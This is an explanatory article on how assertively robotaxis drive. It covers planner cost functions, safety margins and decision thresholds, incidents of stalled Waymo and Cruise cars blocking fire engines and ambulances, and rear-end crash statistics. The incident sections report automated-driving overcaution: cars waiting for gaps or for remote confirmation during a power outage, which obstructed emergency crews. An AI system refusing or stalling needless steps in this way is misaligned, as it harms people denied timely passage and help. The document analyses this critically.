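# How assertively should a robotaxi drive? Overcaution, risk-taking and the balance between them

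## What is being adjusted when a robotaxi is made more assertive?

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with no human driver on board. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does the whole driving task within set limits. These limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, times, weather and speeds in which the system may drive. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had 3,871 robotaxis in ten US metropolitan areas by June 2026 and was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, also run services in the United States, and Baidu's Apollo Go operates in more than ten Chinese cities.

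Robotaxis share the street with people, often where no signal determines who goes first. Drivers negotiate this by edging forward, slowing down or waving. Assertiveness is how readily a vehicle takes a gap, its turn or a way round an obstacle when others might contest it. Overcaution is waiting, yielding or braking when a competent driver would proceed safely. Waymo's cars became noticeably more assertive in 2024 and 2025. In a working ADS, assertiveness depends on several quantities in different parts of the software rather than on a single setting, and some of these quantities are learned from data.

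### From sensors to steering

The driving task breaks down into four steps. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the scene, including where the cyclists, parked vans and lane lines are. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory for the car, which is a path with a time attached to every point. Control then works the steering, motor and brakes so the car follows the trajectory.

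Early systems kept these steps in separate programs and divided planning further. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon University car that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge (a US defence agency's contest for driverless cars in mock city traffic), had one planning layer to choose the streets, one to handle lane changes and precedence at intersections, and one to avoid obstacles. Newer designs use large neural networks for much of this work but follow roughly the same order. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) and a second, slower one that interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

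A separate layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it, acting as a hard backstop, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). How assertively the car drives therefore depends on both stages. If engineers taught the first stage to propose bolder moves but kept a very strict checker, the car might drive as timidly as before.

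In some situations, the car requests help from remote assistance staff, who advise it without steering it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones and requests help identifying which lane is closed. The agent looks at live camera feeds and a 3D view of what the car has detected, then answers. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The ADS evaluates the advice, keeps control throughout, and may still stop. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is ample unless many cars request help at once.

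Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, doubts that "advice" is the right word. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that one additional input is enough to make someone a driver, and suggests that a Waymo car may in effect drop for tens of seconds to a level of automation at which a human shares the task. The dispute is mostly about legal responsibility. The relevant points for assertiveness are how often the software requests help and whether the car moves while it waits for the answer.

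### Where assertiveness enters

At a four-way stop, a robotaxi may arrive first and have the turn while a human driver approaching from the right is slowing but has not yet stopped. A confident human in the robotaxi's place would go. Whether the robotaxi goes depends first on what it predicts the other driver will do. If its prediction model gives a high chance that the other car will stop, the robotaxi can go; if the model extends the car's present motion in a straight line, it predicts a collision. The decision also depends heavily on whether the software treats the other driver's behaviour as fixed or as something the robotaxi's own movement will influence. Planning that accounts for such reactions is called interaction-aware. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had a simple version by 2011. When other drivers did not give its car a turn, the car advanced a little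 to show its intention. Chris Urmson, one of the project's leaders, said the car could not drive in the real world without that behaviour.

Developers can also adjust the weights in a planner's cost function, the sum of penalties and rewards that many planners use to score candidate trajectories. The planner selects the trajectory with the lowest total. The research planner in *LookOut* (2021) penalises overlap with the predicted positions of others, high speed close to them, too short a distance to the vehicle in front, straying from the lane, and harsh acceleration or braking, and it rewards distance travelled. Waiting at the stop line earns no distance, so a larger reward for progress makes the car set off sooner. A smaller penalty on acceleration makes it pull away more briskly, which the human on the right may well read as assertive even though the collision penalty has not changed.

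A planner can have many such numbers. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model translates a user's wish into planner settings, and it has to return a full set of weights from 0 to 10 and a separate set of numerical parameters. "Drive more assertively" needs translating because it does not correspond to any one of them. Some research models do come close to having a single setting for assertiveness. In *Brain-Inspired Modelling and Decision-making for Human-Like Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2022), a single aggressiveness value, used to represent a human driver, lowers the weight on safety and raises the weight on travel efficiency. One value is enough because the model trades off only those two goals.

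Safety margins are a different kind of setting because they define what counts as a conflict. The Autoware Foundation, which publishes open-source driving software, uses two time margins in its intersection planner: one for passing ahead of another vehicle and one for passing behind it. Shortening the first lets the robotaxi go in front of a car that is nearer. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that formalises 19 driving objectives, covers more margins, with separate clearance thresholds for vehicles ahead and to the side, and for people on and off the road. It also has two thresholds for time to collision, and the same number of seconds can represent a different degree of caution in each. The calculation for another vehicle assumes that both keep their current velocity, while the one for a pedestrian or cyclist assumes that the person suddenly stops and the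 car keeps going.

The method of combining clearance violations into a score also matters. Chang and colleagues scored each trajectory either by its worst violation or by the sum of all its violations. Scoring by the worst violation favours a path that never comes extremely close to anything, while summing penalises continual small encroachments. Two teams could therefore agree on every threshold and still build cars that choose different paths.

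Timers also affect how long the car waits. In the Autoware planner, a predicted collision switches the state to "stop" at once, but the state returns to "go" only after the way has looked safe for a set period. This delay keeps the decision from switching rapidly back and forth, but it also biases the planner towards waiting. At our four-way stop, a pedestrian who shifts about near the kerb could keep interrupting the safe period the car needs before it can go. Where something blocks the view, the planner can have the car stop for a set time and then creep forward at a set speed to look. Each of these durations and speeds is adjustable.

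A limit on waiting can also come from outside the car. In the 2007 DARPA contest, vehicles could "stop and stare" for at most ten seconds. Waymo's cars treat a traffic signal without power as a four-way stop, but Waymo (2026) told a California regulator in a filing that they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait until someone replies. How long they wait then depends on how busy the staff are.

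In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal can always outweigh a small loss on another, so enough progress can justify a slightly higher collision risk. Some engineers dislike this, and the alternative is to rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) sets out such a scheme from nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and no advantage on a lower-ranking rule can make up for a worse violation of a higher-ranking one.

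The example from Censi and colleagues fits the four-way stop if we add a double-parked van on the far side. The car can stay behind the van, squeeze past inside its lane with too little clearance, or cross the lane line and pass with room to spare. Censi and colleagues rank "do not get blocked" above both lane keeping and clearance. The car then squeezes past if lane keeping outranks clearance, and crosses the line if the order is reversed. If "do not get blocked" were ranked last instead, a car that had stopped at a proper distance from the van would stay there, because staying would break only the least important rule. The three cars could behave in these different ways even with identical sensors and margins.

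Censi and colleagues add that the clearance threshold is a good candidate for learning from data, so that a car adapts to the local driving culture while the safety rules keep priority. Recent systems learn much more than one threshold. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of skilled human driving, and a system that imitates people picks up some of their readiness to go. Waymo now has far more mileage from its own driverless cars than from human drivers. It trains the ADS by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the software is rewarded or penalized for its actions. An automated "Critic" flags poor driving, both simulated and real, and the company generates better alternatives as training material. The Critic's criteria range from safety and compliance with traffic law to how smoothly the car turns and how the braking feels. Waymo has not published figures for how it weighs these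 criteria against one another.

An engineer who wants the robotaxi to leave the stop line sooner might therefore keep every margin and timer the same, have the Critic mark hesitation there as a fault, and retrain the software. The robotaxi may then hesitate less at other kinds of junction too. The result also depends on the simulator. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other cars don't respond to what the robotaxi does, which Waymo gives as a reason for using simulations in which they do. Software trained only on replays would never learn that edging forward can make another driver yield.

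### Two errors and a threshold

At the stop line, the car can make two kinds of error: it can wait when nobody was going to cross its path (a needless stop), or proceed when somebody was (a missed conflict). Elementary decision theory gives the point at which one risk outweighs the other.

Let p be the probability that the conflict is real, C_stop the cost of a needless stop and C_miss the cost of a missed conflict. Going costs C_miss if the conflict is real and nothing if it is not, so the expected cost of going is p × C_miss. Stopping costs C_stop if there was no conflict, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_stop. Stopping is the better choice when

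p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_stop,

which rearranges to

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss).

If a missed conflict is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the car should stay put unless it is about 99.9% sure that the way is clear. For encounters at the threshold, about 1,000 stops will be needless for every one that prevents a conflict, yet the policy still minimises expected loss. Much of what looks like timidity to the driver behind could therefore be correct. The ratio of 1,000 is only illustrative. If a death is weighed against ten seconds of delay, the ratio becomes so large that the threshold falls almost to zero and the car hardly moves in traffic.

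So far the only harm counted for a needless stop has been delay, but on a moving road the stop can also get the car hit from behind. With the delay still at 1 unit, a missed conflict at 1,000 and a rear-end crash at 500, a one-in-500 chance that a needless stop leads to such a crash adds an average of 1 unit per stop. C_stop rises from 1 to 2, and the threshold doubles to about 0.002. If the chance is one in 50, C_stop is 11 and the threshold is about 0.011, eleven times the original. Applying the same crash risk to justified stops barely changes these figures. A car that brakes for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a conflict would then add to the total harm. The danger from behind is slight for a car already standing at a stop line and greater for one that brakes sharply at speed, so no single threshold suits both.

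The formula is a simplification. A real planner repeats the choice many times a second, can creep forward instead of going or stopping, and often gets more information by waiting a moment. More important, p is an estimate. Two cars with the same threshold will behave quite differently if one estimates the chance of a conflict at 1% and the other correctly estimates it at 0.01%. A car can therefore become more assertive in two ways that look the same to a bystander: its makers can accept more risk, or its predictions can improve so that it no longer stops for conflicts that were never there.

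### Who oversees the result

C_stop also depends on whose delay is counted. A needless stop delays the passengers and the drivers, buses and fire engines behind them, but the operator's accounts do not include the delay to those behind. Public bodies deal with the consequences of the settings the company chooses.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected accidents and issues recommendations but cannot enforce them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants and suspends permits to test and deploy automated vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises companies to carry passengers in them.

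The CPUC also collects data on "stoppage events", which are directly relevant to caution. It defines them as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each case.

NHTSA's main tool here is the software recall, a formal safety-defect filing whose remedy is a software change. The cars do not have to go to a workshop, and the company may have updated the whole fleet before it files. The filing must still describe the defect and the remedy, so it leaves a dated public record of a change in how the cars drive.

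## How have cautious robotaxis obstructed traffic?

A robotaxi may block a street for several reasons, and only one of them is overcaution in the strict sense, where the planner itself hesitates. The car may instead have entered a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue, for instance after a fault or a collision. It may have lost its connection to the company's staff, or it may be connected but waiting in a queue for an answer. The driver behind cannot tell these causes apart, but they need different remedies. For example, making the planner more assertive would not help a car that has lost its connection.

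### Timid planning

In the best-known case, a Google car being tested in 2009 could not get through a four-way stop. It was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, which human drivers often don't do, and they kept edging forward. The New York Times told the story in September 2015, and The Week repeated it along with an expert's verdict that the car was "too safe". By then, Google had long since programmed its cars to edge forward themselves.

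The Robot Report carried a cyclist's account of meeting a Google car that had reached the stop line just before him and had the right of way. He balanced on his bike without putting a foot down. The car stood still for several seconds and then inched forward, and he thought its sensors detected movement as he rocked the handlebars to stay upright. A car that waits for a cyclist to be completely still can be delayed for a long time, because a balancing cyclist keeps moving slightly.

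Chris Urmson conceded in July 2015 that Google's self-driving cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be" (Fortune, 2015). They braked for minor threats, stopped completely at stop signs and never crossed a double yellow line. Google planned to have them cut corners when turning, inch forward at stop signs and pause less often.

In August 2018, The Information, a technology news site, reported residents' complaints about the vans Waymo was testing in Chandler, Arizona, after speaking to more than a dozen people in and around the city. Many of the problems arose at an unprotected left turn near Waymo's office, according to Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018). The vans hesitated at this turn, which crosses traffic that has right of way and has no signal phase to hold that traffic back. Digital Trends' *Not everyone is happy with Waymo's self-driving cars,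 report says* also described abrupt braking and trouble merging onto busy highways.

One woman said she had almost collided with a van that stopped suddenly while trying to turn right. A man said he had driven round the vans illegally out of frustration, so their caution had led him to take a risk. Waymo replied that its cars were "continually learning" and that safety was its highest priority, as Silicon Republic's *Alphabet's Waymo responds to local fury at self-driving cars* reported. All three accounts rest on The Information's article. They indicate what annoyed people in Chandler but don't show how often it happened.

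### Stalled cars in San Francisco, 2022 and 2023

By 2022 both Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, were running driverless cars in San Francisco. The city received reports of 92 unplanned stops between 29 May and 31 December of that year, according to *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023). It logged almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023, but that figure also includes erratic driving and traffic violations.

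Mission Local (2023) published 55 reports about driverless cars, written by firefighters up to 8 August 2023. On 7 June, a driverless car blocked a fire engine inside its station, and it took over eight minutes to get the car into manual mode. On 26 July, a Cruise car stopped right next to an engine at a fire and stayed there for about half an hour.

In other reports, the car was moving when it should have stopped. A firefighter smashed the window of a Cruise car in January because it kept advancing on crews and hoses. In March, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught fallen transit wires on their roofs and kept driving uphill. About half of the fifteen cases that Mission Local described are of this kind, so the 55 reports are not all cases of overcaution. More assertive software might well have made these intrusions worse.

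During the long stops, too, the car was more likely in a minimal risk condition or waiting for staff than hesitating over a gap in traffic. When a car stood in front of a fire station for eight minutes, firefighters could see only that it had stopped.

Cruise provided the closest thing to a count of minimal risk conditions. At a CPUC meeting on 7 August 2023, it reported 177 "vehicle retrieval events", which had taken 14 minutes on average to resolve. The city objected that Cruise had not explained when it started timing each event, and that the count appeared to leave out cars the company could move without sending a team.

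Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, described such a stop as a 15-minute traffic delay and contrasted it with a "massive" public benefit. That description is fair when the car delays people driving home from work, but a stop can do more harm when it blocks a fire engine or a train. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, had told the CPUC that a fire can double in size in one minute. The city said that blocking a single train for 15 minutes can disrupt Muni, its public transit system, for hours.

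At the meeting, Waymo answered that it had trained 2,500 first responders, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. The city replied that the training did not address current problems and that neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly. Both positions appear in the City and County of San Francisco's slides from the meeting, *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders* (2023).

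Three days later, on 10 August, the CPUC allowed both companies to expand with no limits on area, hours or fleet size. The next day, several driverless cars stalled together in the North Beach district. On 16 August the San Francisco City Attorney (2023) asked the CPUC to suspend its decision. On 17 August a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and collided with it. The Frisc reported that the DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

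The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) saw the North Beach stall as a warning about major events and disasters. In *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), it listed risks including power cuts that darken traffic signals, cellular outages that cut cars off from their human support, and software failures across a fleet.

Sometimes robotaxis that seem too timid to pass each other have stopped because of a collision. In December 2025, a video of three Waymo cars in a "standoff" on a San Francisco street went viral. According to Waymo's statement in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), two empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn in a dead-end street, and staff drove them back to the depot. Human drivers should also stop after a collision.

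### A queue for remote assistance

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars sometimes wait at dark signals for remote staff to confirm that they can go.

According to Waymo's January 2026 filing to the CPUC, signals began failing around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stoppage events, as the CPUC defines them. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. A later SFCTA account refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts events, which averaged about two per car.

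Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could handle them. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The immediate cause of the standstill was a queue of these requests, which a cautious rule had required the cars to send.

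Philip Koopman blamed operational management rather than the software (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's timeline gives his view some support. The company began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm because its facilities had lost power, but it kept offering rides for nearly three more hours.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of a substation fire, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third. One Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

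Dispatchers made 31 calls, totaling more than two and a half hours, to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, so city staff who wanted a car moved were also waiting for Waymo. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reported that at 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck.

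Waymo was slow to give figures. On 9 January it acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the stoppage count three weeks later. The company apologised for the disruption at a city hearing on 2 March, where the number of cars that had needed manual retrieval was given as 63.

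Waymo told the CPUC that an alert now warns it when requests from its cars about dead signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests and cross more decisively. The cars become more assertive because they have better information, and Waymo has not said that it reduced any safety margin.

SFCTA had listed dark signals as a fleet-wide risk two years before the large outage that the company called a "novel challenge". The hotline had also failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

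### Austin and a 50-minute wait

Shortly before 2 am on 1 March 2026, a gunman attacked people on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported that Waymo and the emergency medical service confirmed that a bystander's video of this was genuine.

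In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, Waymo says the car was on its way to collect a passenger and began a U-turn because the road was blocked. Waymo says it "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared during the turn. *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that the car stopped for more than a minute and the ambulance turned round. A police officer got into the car to have it moved. If Waymo's explanation is right, this is the recent case closest to timid planning. Drivers must give way to ambulances, but the car did so while stopped across the road, and a competent driver would probably have finished the turn.

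A second blockage followed a few streets away, where firefighters found four or five Waymo cars queued at a junction with ambulances stuck behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the responders reached Waymo's remote staff. City officials described this at a public meeting on 29 April, which The Austin Chronicle covered. A police lieutenant testified that automated vehicles follow traffic signals more reliably than officers' directions. An emergency medical commander said that Waymo's exclusion zone around the scene was much smaller than the 1,000-foot radius the city expected.

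The officials also said that the blockage on Nueces Street had not affected patient care. Waymo did not attend the meeting, but told the newspaper that it had given officials a detailed, confidential account. It has therefore not publicly explained why the cars stacked up. If the cars failed to recognise the hand signals, the problem was with their perception, and making them more willing to pull into gaps in traffic would not have fixed it.

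Even less is known about the driver who filmed herself stuck between two stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light. In the video, posted on 20 May 2026, she said she had been there for 50 minutes and "probably 10 light cycles". One of the cars then reversed, and a woman from the car behind guided her through the gap. Waymo had not responded to a request for comment when *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* (Wilson, 2026) was published. Popular Science places the incident in California and reports that she said the cars had cut her off.

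The length of the wait is known only from her account. Ten cycles in 50 minutes would mean five minutes per cycle, which is long for a traffic light, so at least one of the numbers is probably rough. She also said the emergency dispatcher already knew about the cars from another caller, which makes a long blockage more believable. Her account doesn't show whether the cars had a fault, had lost their connection or were waiting for staff.

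### Why a stalled fleet is worse than one timid driver

When robotaxis run the same software, one problem can stop many of them at once. Suppose that each of 100 human drivers has a 1% chance of freezing at a dark junction, independently of the others. On average one will freeze, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in a million. If 100 robotaxis share software and an event with a 1% chance stops them all, the average is still one stopped car, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 stop together. SFCTA wrote in 2023 that a fleet "shares a single driver", so that good driving and driving errors may both multiply as fleets grow.

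The cars also share the staff who help them. With Waymo's worldwide figure of 70 agents and an assumed two minutes per request, the staff can answer 35 requests a minute. Waits are usually short at 30 requests a minute, but at 45 the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost nine minutes. These cars slow the traffic around them, and Waymo named increased congestion as one possible reason for the stoppages in December. A fleet can therefore gridlock quite suddenly, as Waymo's did at around 5 pm.

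Drivers can usually get round one stopped car, but when several stop at neighbouring junctions, they block the detours too. A firefighter can get a timid human driver to move with a shout or a wave, but may have to telephone the company to move an empty car, and most San Francisco firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls. In May 2023, a San Francisco firefighter leaned through the window of a Waymo car blocking a fire truck and spoke to an attendant. The window closed while they were talking, and the attendant could not move the car.

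Events that stop a whole fleet also tend to happen when emergency crews most need clear streets. On the day of the outage, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department were up 58%. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of stopped cars blocking emergency crews.

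### What the counts leave out

Few of these counts include the number of miles driven. SFCTA estimated that driverless cars covered 7 million miles in San Francisco in 2022, about 0.2% of all driving in the city. Dividing the 92 reported stops by those miles would not give a usable rate, because the reports cover only seven months and the city believed it heard of only a fraction of incidents.

Figures for minutes of delay are also missing. Each stoppage event lasts at least two minutes, so the 1,593 events in December add up to at least 53 hours stopped. Waymo objects that the count is a poor measure of its cars' effect on traffic, because it includes cars held up at congested merges or behind other stationary vehicles. Some of the cars it retrieved were also parked out of the way. The objection is reasonable, but the times and places needed to settle the matter are in reports that Waymo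 files with the CPUC and treats as confidential. At the March hearing, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The most important missing evidence is a comparison with human drivers. San Francisco's filings don't include a count of human drivers who block fire engines or freeze at dark signals, and on 20 December the congestion was bad enough for police to direct traffic by hand. People may be quicker to report an empty car than a double-parked van. But city staff busy with an emergency often report nothing, and SFMTA's transit controllers heard of more blockages that night than anyone recorded. Nobody has measured either bias. Austin's public dashboard has the same weakness. It lists 248 incidents since 2023 but mixes stalled cars with collisions and near misses, and the city has not verified the reports.

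SFMTA argues that preparing for a larger fleet or a larger disaster matters more than measuring exactly how much delay the cars caused in December. That is sensible for emergency planning, because a single 40-minute delay to an ambulance is reason enough to act. It is still unknown whether robotaxis block the street more often per mile than taxis with drivers.

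## Do cautious robotaxis get hit from behind more often?

Newer data from Waymo suggest that, in crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, other drivers rear-end its cars about as often per mile as they rear-end human-driven cars. The main difference is that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front less often. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly does give the driver behind less time to stop, and most early crash reports described a human driver rear-ending a self-driving car, but the newer data point to a smaller effect than those reports seemed to show.

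### Early crash reports from California

California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report any crash that causes damage or injury. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers the 26 crashes that companies reported between September 2014 and March 2017, 22 of them from Google. Rear-end collisions made up 62% of these crashes, compared with NHTSA's estimate of about 30% for conventional cars. Only one test car hit the vehicle in front, and a human was driving the test car at the time. In 12 of the 26 crashes, a vehicle travelling in the same direction hit a stationary test car.

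*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a later paper on Waymo's supervised testing, shows the same pattern. It lists 14 actual rear-end collisions and two simulated ones, and in all but one of the 16 the other vehicle ran into the Waymo car. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo car had stopped for a traffic signal or sign, or was slowing gradually for one or for traffic ahead. Human drivers do that too, so overcaution is a poor explanation for those eight.

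A high share of rear-end crashes is also weak evidence that they happen more often. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, 30 of them rear-end. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet also has 30 rear-end crashes, but only 18 of other kinds. Its rear-end share is 62%, compared with 30% for the human drivers, even though it is hit from behind no more often than they are.

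Favarò and colleagues interpreted their own figure this way, suggesting that the technology was preventing the other kinds of crash. Their mileage data make that hard to accept. The test cars had one reported crash per 42,000 miles, compared with one per 500,000 for conventional cars, and a fleet that had prevented most other crashes should have had fewer crashes per mile overall. But the companies were also reporting very light contact. Two of the 26 crashes left no damage on either vehicle, and few human drivers would tell the police about such a bump. With so few crashes and such different reporting rules, we can't tell from the California reports whether the cars' caution made them more likely to be hit.

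### Rear-end crashes per mile

Robotaxi crashes are still reported more completely than human drivers' crashes. A 2021 federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, requires operators to report crashes that would never reach a police database. Waymo says that 41% of the collisions it reports change each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For human drivers, NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes, and an even larger share of those that only damage property, are never reported to police. A fair comparison therefore has to exclude minor bumps.

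Waymo's safety data hub counts crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. It covers 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records for the same areas and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark to allow for unreported crashes. The table gives the number of Waymo crashes, the number expected for human drivers over the same distance, and both rates per million miles.

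| Crash type and outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, injury | 73 | 139 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Front-to-rear, airbag | 28 | 48 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Intersection, injury | 13 | 340 | 0.06 | 1.54 |
| Intersection, airbag | 11 | 206 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

Front-to-rear crashes with injuries were 48% below the benchmark, and those in which an airbag deployed were 42% below. Waymo marks both differences as statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals by crash type. A simple Poisson calculation, which treats the benchmark as exact, gives a 95% interval of 34% to 59% for the first reduction and 16% to 61% for the second.

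Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as the human benchmark. They make up a larger share of its injury crashes, roughly 47% compared with 16%, because its crashes at intersections almost disappeared. The shares alone are therefore a misleading measure of how often its cars are in rear-end crashes.

### Who runs into whom?

The front-to-rear category counts crashes in which a robotaxi hits the car in front together with crashes in which another driver hits the robotaxi from behind. Only the second kind of crash could result from overcaution.

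*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 Californian crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system to five crashes of human-driven cars, controlling for place, day of the week and time of day. The odds ratio for a rear-end crash was 0.457 (95% interval 0.317 to 0.659), so an automated vehicle's crash was less likely to be a rear-end crash than a human-driven car's. Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret this as a lower risk, but their model includes only crashes and doesn't account for mileage, so the ratio can't show how often either group crashes.

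Their result also seems to contradict the high rear-end shares in the other studies, partly because the studies use different human comparisons. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's raw data, another vehicle had hit the human-driven car from behind in 45% of crashes, while Favarò and colleagues used a rear-end share of 30% and Waymo's injury benchmark works out at 16%. The same robotaxi record can look better or worse than human driving depending on which figure is used.

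Abdel-Aty and Ding counted 319 rear-end crashes between an ADS-equipped vehicle and a human-driven one. The human-driven vehicle hit the ADS-equipped vehicle from behind in 252 of them, and the ADS-equipped vehicle hit the human-driven one in the other 67. In most of those 67, a person was driving the ADS-equipped vehicle too. Based on their percentages, when the software was driving, the ADS-equipped vehicle was hit from behind about 161 times and hit the vehicle in front about 19 times, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

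Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found almost the same ratio in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, which partly overlap with Abdel-Aty and Ding's data. Jang counted only rear-end crashes that involved a visible injury or worse, a tow or an airbag deployment. In these crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front 0.121 times for every time they were hit from behind, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The ratio for human drivers is 1, because each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Without Waymo, the dominant operator, the ratio for driverless vehicles is 0.143, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

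A ratio this low could mean that robotaxis seldom hit the car in front, that other drivers hit them unusually often, or both. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking would distort the measure, but sees no sign of it in these crashes because the driverless vehicles were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). That check is weak, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may well still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

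Combining Jang's ratio with Waymo's mileage suggests that roughly 65 of Waymo's 73 front-to-rear injury crashes were hits from behind and eight were hits on the vehicle ahead. The human benchmark of 139 counts vehicles rather than collisions, so about half of them, or 70, would be cars hit from behind. For airbag crashes, the same split gives 25 for Waymo and 24 for human drivers. On this estimate, nearly all of Waymo's advantage in rear-end crashes comes from hitting the vehicle ahead less often.

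The estimate is uncertain. Jang's ratio covers several companies and an earlier period, and the result depends on Waymo's correction for unreported injuries. Without that correction, the human figure of 70 would fall to about 47, and Waymo's cars would seem to be hit more often than human drivers' cars. However, the injury count may understate Waymo's collisions relative to human drivers', because an empty robotaxi has no one in it to injure. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. The airbag comparison depends less on who is in the robotaxi and needs no correction for unreported injuries, although Waymo thinks some of human drivers' airbag crashes also go unreported.

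All these figures are averages across whole fleets. Nobody has published rear-end rates for the same robotaxi under more and less cautious settings, which would test the question directly.

### When does a needless stop cause a crash?

Whether a particular stop leads to a collision depends on the follower's headway (the time gap to the car in front), on how long the follower takes to react and on how hard each car brakes. Suppose that both cars travel at speed v. The front car brakes at a rate a until it stops, which takes a distance of v²/2a. The follower keeps its speed for a reaction time t, then brakes at a lower or equal rate b and needs another v²/2b. It stops in time if its headway h satisfies

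h ≥ t + (v/2) × (1/b − 1/a).

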